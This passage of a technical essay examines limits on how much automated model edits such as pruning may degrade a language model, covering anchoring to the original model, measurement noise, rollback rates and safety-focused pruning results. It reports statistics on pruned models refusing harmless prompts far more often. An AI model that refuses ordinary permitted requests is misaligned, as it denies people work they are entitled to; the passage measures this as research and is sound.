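A limit on losses also needs a reference model. If each of twenty edits is allowed to lose up to 0.5 points against its predecessor, the final model can be 10 points worse than the original without any edit breaking the limit. Comparing every candidate with the original keeps the total measured loss within 0.5 points, however many edits the program accepts.

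Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. Each trial in a series can show that a new drug is not much worse than the last one, while the drugs gradually get worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for updates to a diagnostic program. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the program detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people that it clears. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating which one got worse. The approval rule required an improvement on one measure and allowed a loss of up to 5 points on the other. Both measures fell from about 79% to 72% when the rule compared each update with the last approved version, but only to about 78% when it compared each update with the original.

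Comparing only with the original has a different weakness, because it doesn't protect later improvements. In a second simulation, the updates improved at first, then alternately got worse and better. The program started at 70% on both measures and ended at 75% under the rule anchored to the original, and at 80% under the rule anchored to the last approved version.

Feng and colleagues also tried a rule that compares each update with every version approved so far. It did well in both simulations, ending at 78% in the first and 80% in the second. It was slower when every update was a large and genuine improvement, averaging 75% over the run, compared with 77% for the rule anchored to the last version. For compression, a developer may need only the original model as an anchor, since it is the standard, but a loop meant to improve a model also needs the later anchors.

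Noise weakens any of these limits. Suppose a program compares two models on the same 1,000 harmful requests, and on 2% of them one model refuses and the other doesn't. The measured change in refusal rate then has a standard error of about 0.45 points. A model whose true refusal rate has fallen by 1.2 points would pass a limit of 0.5 points about 6% of the time, and a long search gives many such models a chance to pass.

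A safety margin makes the limit on measured loss stricter than the limit on true loss. To keep the chance of accepting an edit with a true loss of 0.5 points to 5%, the developer must subtract 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.74 points, from the 0.5-point limit. An edit could then pass only if measured refusal rose by at least 0.24 points, and about 70% of harmless edits would fail. Passing 95% of harmless edits at the same 5% risk would take about 8,700 requests.

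Feng and colleagues' stricter rules divide an error budget among the tests, much as *SGM* does. They concluded that such rules can't control errors indefinitely without rejecting too many good updates, and suggested that experts do a full review every couple of years.

### What a low rollback rate shows

A program with rollback saves the model before each edit and restores the saved copy if the edited model breaks a limit. Kodathala and Vunnam used this method to prune two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and set the limit at a 15% rise in perplexity per step. Their agent was Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash. At each step it received the Qwen3 model's current perplexity, the outcome of the previous step, and two scores for every layer. One score was based on the size of the weights and the strength of their inputs, and the other on how steeply the loss changed with the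 weights. The agent then named the layers to prune and the further share of weights to remove from each, between 1% and 15%. After a rollback, the program sent the agent advice to be more conservative.

The agent removed about 45% of the weights. FreebaseQA, in the table, is a set of factual questions.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Rollbacks | 2 of 21 steps | 4 of 40 steps |
| Perplexity measured by the search | 22.1 to 29.5 | 27.9 to 53.1 |
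| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 9.7 to 19.1 | 13.6 to 39.4 |
| MMLU accuracy | 77.4% to 56.7% | 71.3% to 44.4% |
| FreebaseQA accuracy | 50.6% to 25.2% | 32.4% to 2.1% |

The larger model kept about three quarters of its exam score and half of its factual accuracy. The smaller one lost nearly all of its factual accuracy. Both did better than when they were pruned in a fixed pattern that removes four of every eight weights, which left the larger model with 36.3% on MMLU and 1.3% on FreebaseQA. That comparison doesn't isolate the agent's contribution, because the agent's program could remove weights in any pattern and used a better measure of each weight's importance. Kodathala and Vunnam didn't compare it with the established methods that can also remove weights in any pattern.

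They interpret rollback rates of 9.5% and 10% as evidence that the agent mostly made correct decisions and learned from its mistakes. But the rates are almost equal, even though one model was damaged far more than the other. The rollback rate depends heavily on the size of the steps relative to the limit. The average accepted step raised perplexity by 1.5% in the larger model and 1.8% in the smaller one, far below the limit of 15%. Nineteen accepted steps just inside the limit would have multiplied the larger model's perplexity by 14 without triggering a rollback.

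A low rate would be more informative if the limit were measured from the original model. Neither finished model would have passed a 15% limit measured that way, because their perplexity rose by 34% and 90% overall. Even then, the rate would not show whether factual knowledge was preserved, because the rule never tested it.

### Safety as the criterion

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* describes a search with safety as its main criterion. The program collects a language model's own answers, uses a classifier to label them safe or unsafe, and looks for weights that are more active during the unsafe ones. It then removes 10% of the weights in one component at a time, until it has removed about 3% of the whole model.

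The researchers compared three versions on Mistral-7B. The one-pass version prunes every component equally. The greedy version always prunes the component that seems most involved in unsafe answers. Beam search, described earlier as a remedy for local optima, follows several sequences of cuts and is meant to favour those that lower the probability of unsafe answers without lowering that of safe ones. Another language model rated usefulness from 1 to 10.

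| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| One-pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

One-pass pruning ruined the model. Greedy and beam search both nearly eliminated unsafe answers but made the model moderately less useful. They differed by about three unsafe answers in 600, too few to show that beam search is safer, and beam search took more than five times as long. The pruned model also resisted jailbreaks better, although the search hadn't scored jailbreak resistance. The PAIR attack succeeded 54% of the time against the original model and 22% against the beam-search model.

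Refusals of harmless prompts doubled. The researchers chose the final model by its unsafe answers and its usefulness in ordinary conversation, and neither measure covers harmless prompts that look dangerous. A constraint limiting the rise in such refusals to 5 points would have ruled out both of the better models. When applied to other models, the same method raised refusals of harmless prompts from 42.5% to 65.0% in Gemma 7B and lowered them from 43.0% to 24.3% in a version of Llama 3 whose safety training had broken down.

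The safety scores also depend on one classifier, Llama Guard 4, which labelled both the answers that guided the pruning and those in the final test. It caught 69% of unsafe content in its developer's tests, so some of the improvement could come from unsafe answers of a kind it tends to miss. A second language model agreed with its labels 84% of the time, so missed answers are unlikely to explain all of the fall from 22.8% to about 1%, but the true rate may well be higher than 1%.

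### Behaviours nobody listed

The main objection to all these rules is that no list of behaviours is complete, because nobody can write a separate limit for every language, topic and style of request that a model handles. Even a listed behaviour can degrade if its measure doesn't capture it well. In Koltcov and colleagues' pruning runs, correctness fell while BLEU stayed within its limit.

One reply is to limit how far the edited model's outputs may move from the original's, whatever the outputs are about. Ikram and colleagues do this with a Bregman divergence, which takes the change in loss and subtracts the change that the slope at the original outputs predicts. For an ordinary language-model loss, the loss on a token *y* is log Σ exp(zⱼ) − z_y, where *z* stands for the logits. Subtracting the slope removes the term that depends on *y* and leaves

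log Σ exp(zⱼ) − log Σ exp(z⁰ⱼ) − Σ Pⱼ (zⱼ − z⁰ⱼ) = D(P‖Q)

where *z*⁰ stands for the original model's logits, and *P* and *Q* for the two models' probabilities. This is the KL divergence from earlier sections. The correct answer has dropped out, so any text can serve as a check, including text for which nobody has written a test. In Ikram and colleagues' experiments, abilities fell by less than 1% on average across several benchmarks.

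However, the limit applies only to the reference text, which they acknowledge is a proxy for the abilities that matter. The limit is averaged over that text, so it can miss a large change in a rare behaviour. The developer also has to exempt whatever the edit is supposed to correct.

Limiting the size of the edit requires no data. If an edit changes one matrix by Δ, the matrix's output for any input *x* can change by at most ‖Δ‖ · ‖x‖, where ‖Δ‖ is the most that Δ can stretch a vector. This bound holds even for inputs nobody anticipated, but later layers can amplify the change, so a useful bound on the final output may require an edit too small to do anything. Size is also a poor guide to effect, because a model is far more sensitive to some changes than to others, as Ling and colleagues' edit of 16 numbers showed. Ikram and colleagues therefore steer edits into directions of low curvature,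 which again requires reference data.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, argue that rigid constraints protect only what they explicitly cover. Their method chooses the weights *W* of a matrix to minimise

Σ ‖KᵢW − Vᵢ‖² + λ² ‖W − W₀‖² + μ² ‖K₀W − V₀‖²

The first sum is the error on all the facts edited so far. The second term penalises distance from the original weights *W*₀, and the third penalises changed outputs on a set of anchor inputs. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 89.9% had succeeded, compared with 66.8% for AlphaEdit. Without the distance penalty, 87.0% had succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B did best without the distance penalty, so the evidence that limiting an edit's size helps is mixed. A tight limit on size would also be unsuitable for pruning, which has to remove a large part of the model.

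The third reply is to leave some behaviours out of the search and test them only on the finished model. The search can't have exploited those tests, so the results give some idea of how well its constraints protect behaviours that the constraints don't name. Suppose a developer draws ten behaviours at random from a long list, withholds them from the search, and finds all ten undamaged. At 95% confidence, up to about 26% of the behaviours on the list could still be damaged, and the calculation doesn't cover behaviours that nobody thought to list. If the tests reveal damage and the developer changes the search in response, the next finished model needs new tests.

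Keeping a behaviour out of the search's constraints so that it can serve as an audit leaves it unprotected during the search, which would be reckless for something as important as refusal. A developer can avoid this by constraining one form of the behaviour and auditing another. For example, they could constrain the search to preserve refusal of plain harmful requests, then audit the edited model by adding to such requests the kind of adversarial suffix that exposed the damage in Chhabra and Khalili's pruned Llama 2.
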